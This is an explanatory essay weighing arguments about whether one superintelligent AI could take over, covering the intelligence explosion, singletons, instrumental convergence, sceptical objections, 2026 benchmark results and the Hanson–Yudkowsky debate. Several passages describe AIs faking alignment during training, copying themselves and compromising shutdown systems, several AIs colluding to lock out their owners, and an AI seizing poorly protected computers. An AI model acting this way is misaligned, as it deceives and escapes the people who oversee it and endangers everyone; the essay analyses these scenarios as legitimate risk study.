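# Arguments that no single superintelligent AI will dominate or destroy humanity and other AIs

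## The takeover scenario and the points at which sceptics reject it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the best-known version of the scenario, a single system becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field, including science and strategy. It does so before any rival and uses its lead to subdue everyone else, including other AIs. This version draws on two older ideas, the intelligence explosion and the singleton.

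### Good's explosion and Bostrom's singleton

The first idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

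Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition, as James Barrat points out in a piece on Gizmodo. Good had been blunter six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His argument leaves open whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, in which case the explosion would fizzle out, and whether several machines might go through it at the same time. Much of the later dispute is about these two questions.

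The second idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, since it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. A bad one would ruin the whole of civilisation, because no outside power would remain to compete with it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route he named was a breakthrough in AI that gave one power a decisive lead, which it could then use to stop others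 from catching up.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. An actor with this advantage may decline to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world with them, though historians can argue about whether it could have. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's reply that much of what holds people back in such a position would not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a system that valued each further unit of resources as much as the last would take that bet at anything better than even odds.

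### The six steps

Together the two ideas give a chain of six steps:

1. People build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do.
2. The AGI speeds up its own improvement.
3. One system gets far ahead of all the others.
4. That system turns its lead into physical power.
5. Its goals give it a reason to take control.
6. Neither people nor other AIs stop it.

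The usual reason for believing the first two is that nothing marks human intelligence as a natural limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Its statement *The Problem* (2024) lists the advantages of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas a developer can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a system for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so the example is better evidence of how fast a machine can pass the human level than of whether it can reach that level in open-ended work. If it does reach that level,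 it can do AI research, and Good's loop can begin.

Whether one system then gets far ahead depends on how fast AI improves. Writers distinguish a fast takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, from a slow one that takes years. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a stronger version of this argument, which many strategists accept. In this version, once AI does the research, the developer with the best AI also improves fastest, so any gap can only widen.

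Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of this in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a project with a billion-dollar budget with only a modest fraction of the world's output.

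Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because they have a slightly larger set of mental abilities, so a machine with a much larger set might dominate humans. Amadori and colleagues collect possible means of takeover from the literature, including new weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of drones and automated industry. The system need not begin with its own army. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Grace's post, suggested that a takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with an AI serving as strategic adviser to one of them and in charge when the fighting ended.

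Proponents of the scenario expect nobody to stop the system, partly because of its lead and partly because it conceals its aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AIs that fake good behaviour during training and seek power later. By the time people discover the pretence, the AI may have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. If the AI's lead is enormous, the failure to stop it nearly follows from the earlier steps in the scenario, but if the lead is small, proponents need a separate explanation of why rivals of similar strength would fail to act.

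### Why very different goals might all favour power

It is not obvious why a machine would seek power. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses about machine goals, where a "goal" is whatever a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system has feelings. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system uses. A system built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count if it had no better use for them.

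On this account, an AI is dangerous if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and people are in its way. It does not have to hate anyone. Bostrom adds that if other superintelligences of similar power exist, or may exist, strategic considerations complicate these reasons in ways that he said nobody yet fully understood.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has since made part of the argument precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers an agent whose final goals are unknown. Each position the agent could occupy offers a set of gambles, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent picks the gamble with the highest expected value by its own standards. In the simplest case, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same gambles and more. Adding gambles cannot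 make the best one worse, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

Many menus, however, do not nest in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In a second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome (worth 0) and likes all the others equally (worth 1) prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position attracts more agents depends on what agents tend to want, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this dependence.

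Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the main exception. No agent of this kind prefers anything to it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or trying to get it would mean sacrificing too much. Tarsney concludes that in a world of many comparable powers, the usefulness of power may be of little help in predicting what AIs will do. The argument about goals is therefore strongest when one system is already far more powerful than the others.

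David Thorstad, another philosopher, grants that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that an AI would take over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The takeover argument requires AIs that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. The known cases of AIs pursuing the wrong goals are far less extreme. In one, a game-playing agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is weak evidence because a deceptive system would also have refused,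 and Thorstad himself notes that an AI with such plans would be unlikely to announce them.

Experiments have not yet settled the question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. No study gave strong evidence that its results would apply in real use, and the newest models in the sample dated from mid-2025.

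### Where sceptics break the chain

The single-system scenario needs all six steps, so a sceptic has to refute only one. For the same reason, some forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps in such a chain. Sceptics rely mainly on four claims.

Some sceptics reject the scenario at its earliest point because they think general AI is too hard to build, in which case the question of whether one AI could outpace its rivals never arises. In his September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

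Other sceptics accept that AGI is possible but argue that no system can leap far ahead of the rest, because progress consists of many small advances that spread quickly between companies and countries. Still others accept that one system could gain such a lead but doubt that its intelligence would easily give it control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

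Some sceptics reject the last step because they think rivals would check an aggressor. Stephen Omohundro, one of the first to argue that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, gave an early version of this reply in a 2007 talk. He said that people would probably be unable to monitor much faster and more powerful AIs, but that AIs could monitor one another in a large population of humans and machines under a shared constitution. A reader transcribed part of the talk under Grace's post.

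A sceptic can hold all four objections while expecting some AIs to be hostile, because none of them requires AIs to have good goals. But some of the objections defeat fewer arguments for catastrophe than others. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad sets out premise by premise, some misaligned systems will seek power and the problem will grow until humanity is disempowered. This does not require one system to outrun the others, so showing that progress is widely shared would defeat the single-system scenario but not Carlsmith's argument.

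### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

A takeover by one AI would create a singleton with that AI at the top. Several AIs could also take over together and share control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.

Takeover by people who control AI is a different danger, because it can happen when the AI does exactly what they tell it to do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two dangers as a dilemma, in which a misaligned AGI may dominate humanity and an obedient one gives unparalleled power to whoever commands it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how people could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed human supporters, but leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems no longer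 need that support.

An AI might take control and keep people alive, and people might die out without any AI being in control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts AI-driven extinctions into five types by who, if anyone, intended to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody.

People could also lose their influence without an AI seizing power, by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even where no AI gains it. The literature on gradual disempowerment deals with this outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises that literature for leaving out important social mechanisms.

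Sceptics could be right that no single AI will take over, and people could still lose control to several AIs acting together. Suppose that three companies run AIs of about equal strength, and that each AI manages factories, power grids and weapons for its owner. If each AI stands to gain more from working with the other two than from continuing to obey its owner, the three might strike a bargain and lock their owners out.

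### Which evidence bears on which step

The evidence on whether people can build AGI consists of conceptual and mathematical arguments about what machines can do, along with the record of what AI has already done. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated the next two steps, self-improvement and a large lead, at length. Mathematical models show what conditions runaway self-improvement would require, and measurements inside AI companies show how much AI already speeds up research. Market and historical records show how big leads have been and how long they have lasted.

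Analyses of conflict, and of how long it takes to build and test things, bear on the step from intelligence to physical power. Theories of multipolar outcomes, in which many AIs, companies or states hold comparable power, bear on whether anyone would stop an aggressor. So do experiments and incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The experiments also offer some evidence about goals. Only expert forecasts cover the whole chain, but they are not independent support because the forecasters draw on all the other kinds of evidence.

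## Does the difficulty of building general AI rule out a takeover?

The claim that general AI is hard to build is an objection to the first step of the takeover scenario. It can support three different conclusions: general AI might never arrive, it might arrive decades later than its developers expect, or it might arrive through so many small steps that no system ever gets far ahead of the rest.

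The difficulty of building general AI would rule out a takeover only if it meant that people never built it. If it meant that progress was gradual, no single system would gain the sudden lead that a takeover by one AI depends on, although several AIs could still take over together. If it only delays general AI, by eighty years for example, people have more time to prepare, but the danger at the end of that time may be the same.

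### Failed predictions and missing common sense

Forecasts of general AI have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a cycle that has repeated since the 1950s. A breakthrough leads researchers to promise general AI, governments and companies fund the work, progress stalls, and the funding disappears. In the 1980s, for example, companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. The systems failed in unfamiliar cases because the specialists relied on common sense they never thought to write down.

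Mitchell blames four mistaken assumptions. First, people assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus likened to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Second, they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. But machines mastered chess and Go while they still struggled to walk down a crowded pavement. Human perception and movement evolved over so long that people no longer notice how difficult they are. Third, researchers name tests after abilities, such as reading comprehension, and take a high score as proof of the ability, even if the machine used a statistical shortcut. Fourth, people assume that intelligence needs only a brain or a computer, but Mitchell cites evidence that human concepts depend on the body and the emotions.

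This is good evidence that people misjudge how close general AI is, so it supports the view that general AI will arrive later than expected. Mitchell does not say it supports the stronger view that general AI will never arrive, and it doesn't. She leaves open whether larger networks and more data will be enough or whether something more fundamental is missing.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by getting rid of all the people. In her paper, Mitchell doubts that a machine could be so intelligent and yet have so little common sense. In humans, intelligence comes together with emotions, desires and an ordinary understanding of the world, and she sees no evidence that anyone could separate them. Her evidence comes from humans, though, and a dangerous AI would not have to misunderstand people, just as a swindler does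 not have to misunderstand his victims. On Bostrom's account, an AI could know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else.

Newport makes a narrower case, against large language models (LLMs), which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build by training on huge amounts of text. He thinks they are many technical innovations short of superintelligence, and he points out that some of the most impressive AI, including the systems that study proteins and drive cars, has little to do with LLMs. Developers answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport thinks this answer avoids technical detail, and it does need evidence. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. But even if LLMs never lead to superintelligence, something else might. For the near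 future, Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

### Is intelligence a ladder?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of superhuman intelligence itself. He denies that minds stand on a ladder running from small animals up through geniuses to superintelligence. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which a person can't do. Kelly sees the human mind as one specialised kind among many. He also thinks engineering trade-offs will stop any machine from excelling at everything, because a general device does each job worse than a tool made for that job. He therefore expects AI to produce many kinds of minds, none of which beats people at everything.

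Keith Adams (2026) makes a similar complaint in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He writes that fears about superintelligence rest on a word without a technical definition, whereas computer science defines exactly how hard a problem is.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, but a takeover does not require one. People decide what happens to forests even though squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are. An AI would be dangerous if it were much better than people at the skills that win conflicts, such as planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and designing weapons, however bad it was at other tasks. Even MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

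The argument from trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but a large data centre can use millions of times as much power. A general system can also use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a comparison of language models from November, gives some evidence on whether one system can be good at many things. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra led in scientific research tasks, interactive 3D design and robotics, while Fable did better in factual knowledge and physics. The order changes from skill to skill, as Kelly would expect, but the same two general models are at or near the top in all of these areas. The comparison does not show that either model would beat a specialised program at the task the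 program was built for.

Kelly also asks why human intelligence should not already be at or near the maximum, since he knows of no other physical quantity that is infinite. MIRI's argument requires only that the limit be well above the human level, not that intelligence be infinite. Computers that have matched top professionals at a task, such as Go, have usually surpassed them quickly.

The benefit of exceeding human ability depends on the task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Nobody knows whether military strategy is more like noughts and crosses or Go. MIRI's argument makes a ceiling at the human level look like an unlikely coincidence, but it does not show how much extra power an AI would gain by rising above that level.

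### A proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They give Ingenia ideal conditions: error-free data, any learning method that exists or ever will, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

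The standard for success is very low. Suppose that 1,000 behaviours are possible in some situation and that people might display ten of them. A random choice would be right 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than that. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

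Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A method that takes n² steps needs 100 steps when n is 10 and 10,000 when n is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1,000 when n is 10, but about 10³⁰ when n is 100, which is far more than any computer could perform.

The proof works by contradiction:

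1. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each consisting of a string of bits and an answer, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which. This is harder than it sounds, because a simple rule can produce answers that look random to anyone who does not know the rule, as a good cipher does. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved the problem intractable.
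2. Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable learning method. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is none.
4. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia's method cannot exist.

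Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it gives Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it works on any data. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method that exploited this structure might learn from human examples but fail on ciphers, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no tractable method can learn every efficient rule from examples, which computer scientists already knew.

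Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the task of labelling photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The same proof would then show that no machine could feasibly learn this task, yet machines learned it in 2012. It would even show that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is that hard to learn. Some of it may be, since people can encrypt messages with secret keys and no machine could learn to predict the results without the keys. But a machine could be generally intelligent without being able to do this. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable.

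Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, gives a further reason to doubt any proof of this kind: a physical process on Earth has already produced people. If no tractable process could do that, then either evolution was exponentially lucky or computer scientists are wrong about P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. This is a strong argument against the claim that general AI can never be built, but a much weaker one against the claim that it will take a long time, because evolution took billions of years across a whole planet.

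Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out a takeover, because it concerns how closely an AI resembles people. That standard is reasonable for van Rooij and colleagues, who want to stop psychologists from using AI systems as models of the mind. But an AI could behave very differently from any human and still be better than people at breaking into computers.

### What follows if general AI is hard

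If general AI is hard but possible, its difficulty may only delay it. A delay helps only if people use the time to prepare, and it could even make the arrival of general AI more abrupt. Suppose computing power is already sufficient and researchers lack only an idea. While they look for it, companies keep building data centres. Whoever finds the idea can then immediately run the new system on a scale that would have been impossible twenty years earlier.

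The argument that progress towards general AI will be gradual because the problem is hard needs at least three further premises. The difficulty must consist of many obstacles of similar size, with no single large one that could be overcome suddenly. Overcoming the early obstacles must not make the later ones much easier, as it might if AI began to do the research. Rivals must also overcome the obstacles at about the same time.

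Kelly's essay offers some support for the view that progress will be steady. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. If each level costs ten times as much as the last and budgets grow tenfold every three years, a new level arrives only every three years, even though spending grows exponentially. But this holds only as long as AI does not itself reduce the cost of the next level.

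The difficulty of building general AI can also concentrate power. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford to build a leading model for $10 million, but only a handful could for $100 billion, which would leave fewer rivals able to stop an aggressor. The United States was at first the only country with the atomic bomb, partly because the bomb was hard to make. A sceptic who argues that both difficulty and numerous rivals would prevent a takeover therefore has to explain why the difficulty would not reduce the number of rivals.

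### The record of 2026

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments come down to the claim that a machine could in principle have human-level ability but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Without a proof, the best way to test this claim is to look at what machines have learned to do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It is a good test of Mitchell's complaint that AI systems fail in situations unlike their training data. People could solve all the games when the test appeared in March 2026. That summer, ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, still described the games as easy for people and hard for AI.

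| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also found that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports November's perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figure for the standard setup.

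The two setups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize, the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of these changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. Part of what looked like an inability to reason was therefore a memory problem that was easy to fix.

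AI has also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The most striking result is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, but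 they still completed a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

These results refute the claim that AI based on language models can only repeat familiar patterns and cannot cope with new problems. They also make it hard to accept van Rooij and colleagues' view that existing systems fail even the very low standard of their theorem. Kelly wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling every few years. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen sixteenfold in about a year, although one test does not measure intelligence as a whole.

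Other sceptical claims have held up better. Newport published his essay two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the proof does not show how to build superintelligence. The results also don't show that larger language models would be enough, since some of the progress came from better memory and large teams of agents. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system still falls short of the professional on more than half of projects, so it is not yet AGI.

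The ARC results also give some support to the idea that progress will be gradual and widely shared. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Entrants faced a different set of games from OpenAI's models, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a small team with open software reached roughly the same range as a leading company within months. This does not show that the same would happen with a technology that only a few companies could afford to run.

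Mitchell's point that easy things are hard for machines still holds, but less strongly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They based the questions on ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes about text.

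Such lapses matter for a takeover, which would take many steps. If a plan has 100 steps and every one must succeed, an AI that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the plan about 5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Unreliability is therefore an obstacle at present, but a few small improvements could remove most of it, and a gradual rise in reliability could look from outside like a sudden leap in what AI can do. The calculation assumes that the AI cannot correct its mistakes. It often can in ordinary work, but a single mistake might expose a secret plan.

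## One breakthrough or thousands of small advances? The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

If people can build general AI, one project might use it to leave everyone else behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this possibility in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. MIRI published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, runaway rise in a single AI's ability.

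Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that intelligent machines would make the economy grow much faster. Hanson thought growth might speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold within a century. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to his claim that the change would be fast, while Hanson objected to his claim that it would be local, meaning inside one project. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

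### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Some tools help people improve other tools. Computers, for example, help engineers design better chips, which make better computers. UberTool finds a set of tools that improve one another especially well and spends millions on improving them. It plans to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

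The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never meant to take over the world, but he had much of what UberTool would need. He understood earlier than almost anyone how powerful computers would be, knew in detail what the tools should look like, and had a skilled team for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it unusually productive, even at improving tools.

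Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works well only when people get many details right, so nobody worries that a theorist will discover the secret of city design and build a city that overpowers all the others.

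Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The later dispute is mostly about four of them. One is lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose two firms design a lawnmower whose quality depends on 100 equally important choices, and each firm has an even chance of getting each one right. Both firms will usually get between 40 and 60 of them right. If quality depends on only one choice, half the time one firm gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Cumulative advantage, where past wins make future wins easier, also widens the gap. Information leaks narrow it, because rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use.

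Hanson found the historical trend reassuring. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but farming and industry spread their gains far more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on the list but gave most weight to cumulative advantage and to one he added, how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve.

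### Why Yudkowsky thought an AI would succeed

Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart failed because his tools left the human brain as it was. Writing, for example, is mostly thinking of good sentences and arguments, so a word processor that saves only the time writers spent struggling with the typewriter might yield a gain of 2% instead of the expected 20%. Engelbart also depended on the rest of the world for most of his progress. If a firm produces 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% better at producing them, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%.

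Self-improvement can also level off. Yudkowsky imagined a program that makes other programs faster and then works on itself. It becomes 20% faster, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets past 25%, because each gain produces a much smaller one. Something similar happened to EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb and its rules for changing rules, and it became champion of a war game without ever having played a human. After that it stopped improving.

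Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI that understood its own design could redesign itself, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Humans had not done this. Evolution built the brain, the brain invented science, and science gave people the knowledge to build bridges, but the bridge-builders never went back and redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies away, but if it leads to 1.0006, the reaction grows without outside help, so a tiny change in the reactor's design can completely change the result. He expected self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, and thought steady growth unlikely.

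Hanson found the growth equations behind this unpersuasive. He replied that in real economies dozens of things speed one another up, yet the total still grows at a fairly steady rate, with only rare jumps. In his view, a model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns will predict an explosion whether or not one is coming.

Yudkowsky's main historical example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human scientist. The two lines separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic who looks at early humans and predicts that chimpanzees will be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas, since they share 95% of their genes. Evolution has no insight, yet it produced the changes that made the difference, so Yudkowsky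 thought that intelligent designers, or an AI, could find more of them.

Hanson attributed the same event to culture. Humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they had learned and add to it. Chimpanzees could not copy them because useful genes do not cross from one species to another. Among humans, who can copy one another, inventors have never kept such a large lead.

Both explanations fit the evidence. The example supports Yudkowsky's argument by showing that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects. But humans kept their lead because a barrier stopped chimpanzees from getting the same improvements, and an AI would have a comparable barrier only if its improvements didn't spread to others.

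### Would improvements stay inside one system?

Yudkowsky thought AIs would have trouble sharing knowledge and improvements because their designs differ so much. Even two AIs running the same program would in effect think in different languages if each formed its own concepts of things like apples. In 2008 programmers could obtain databases of chess games, but nobody sold understanding that a new AI could plug in. Improvements to an AI's program would be just as hard to sell to an AI with a different program. By the time AIs were clever enough to translate for one another, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to have started before then.

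He added that an AI might acquire a lot of computing power at once. Suppose an AI is improving so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. If it takes over poorly protected computers, or legally rents a large number, it might have ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement runs on the larger system.

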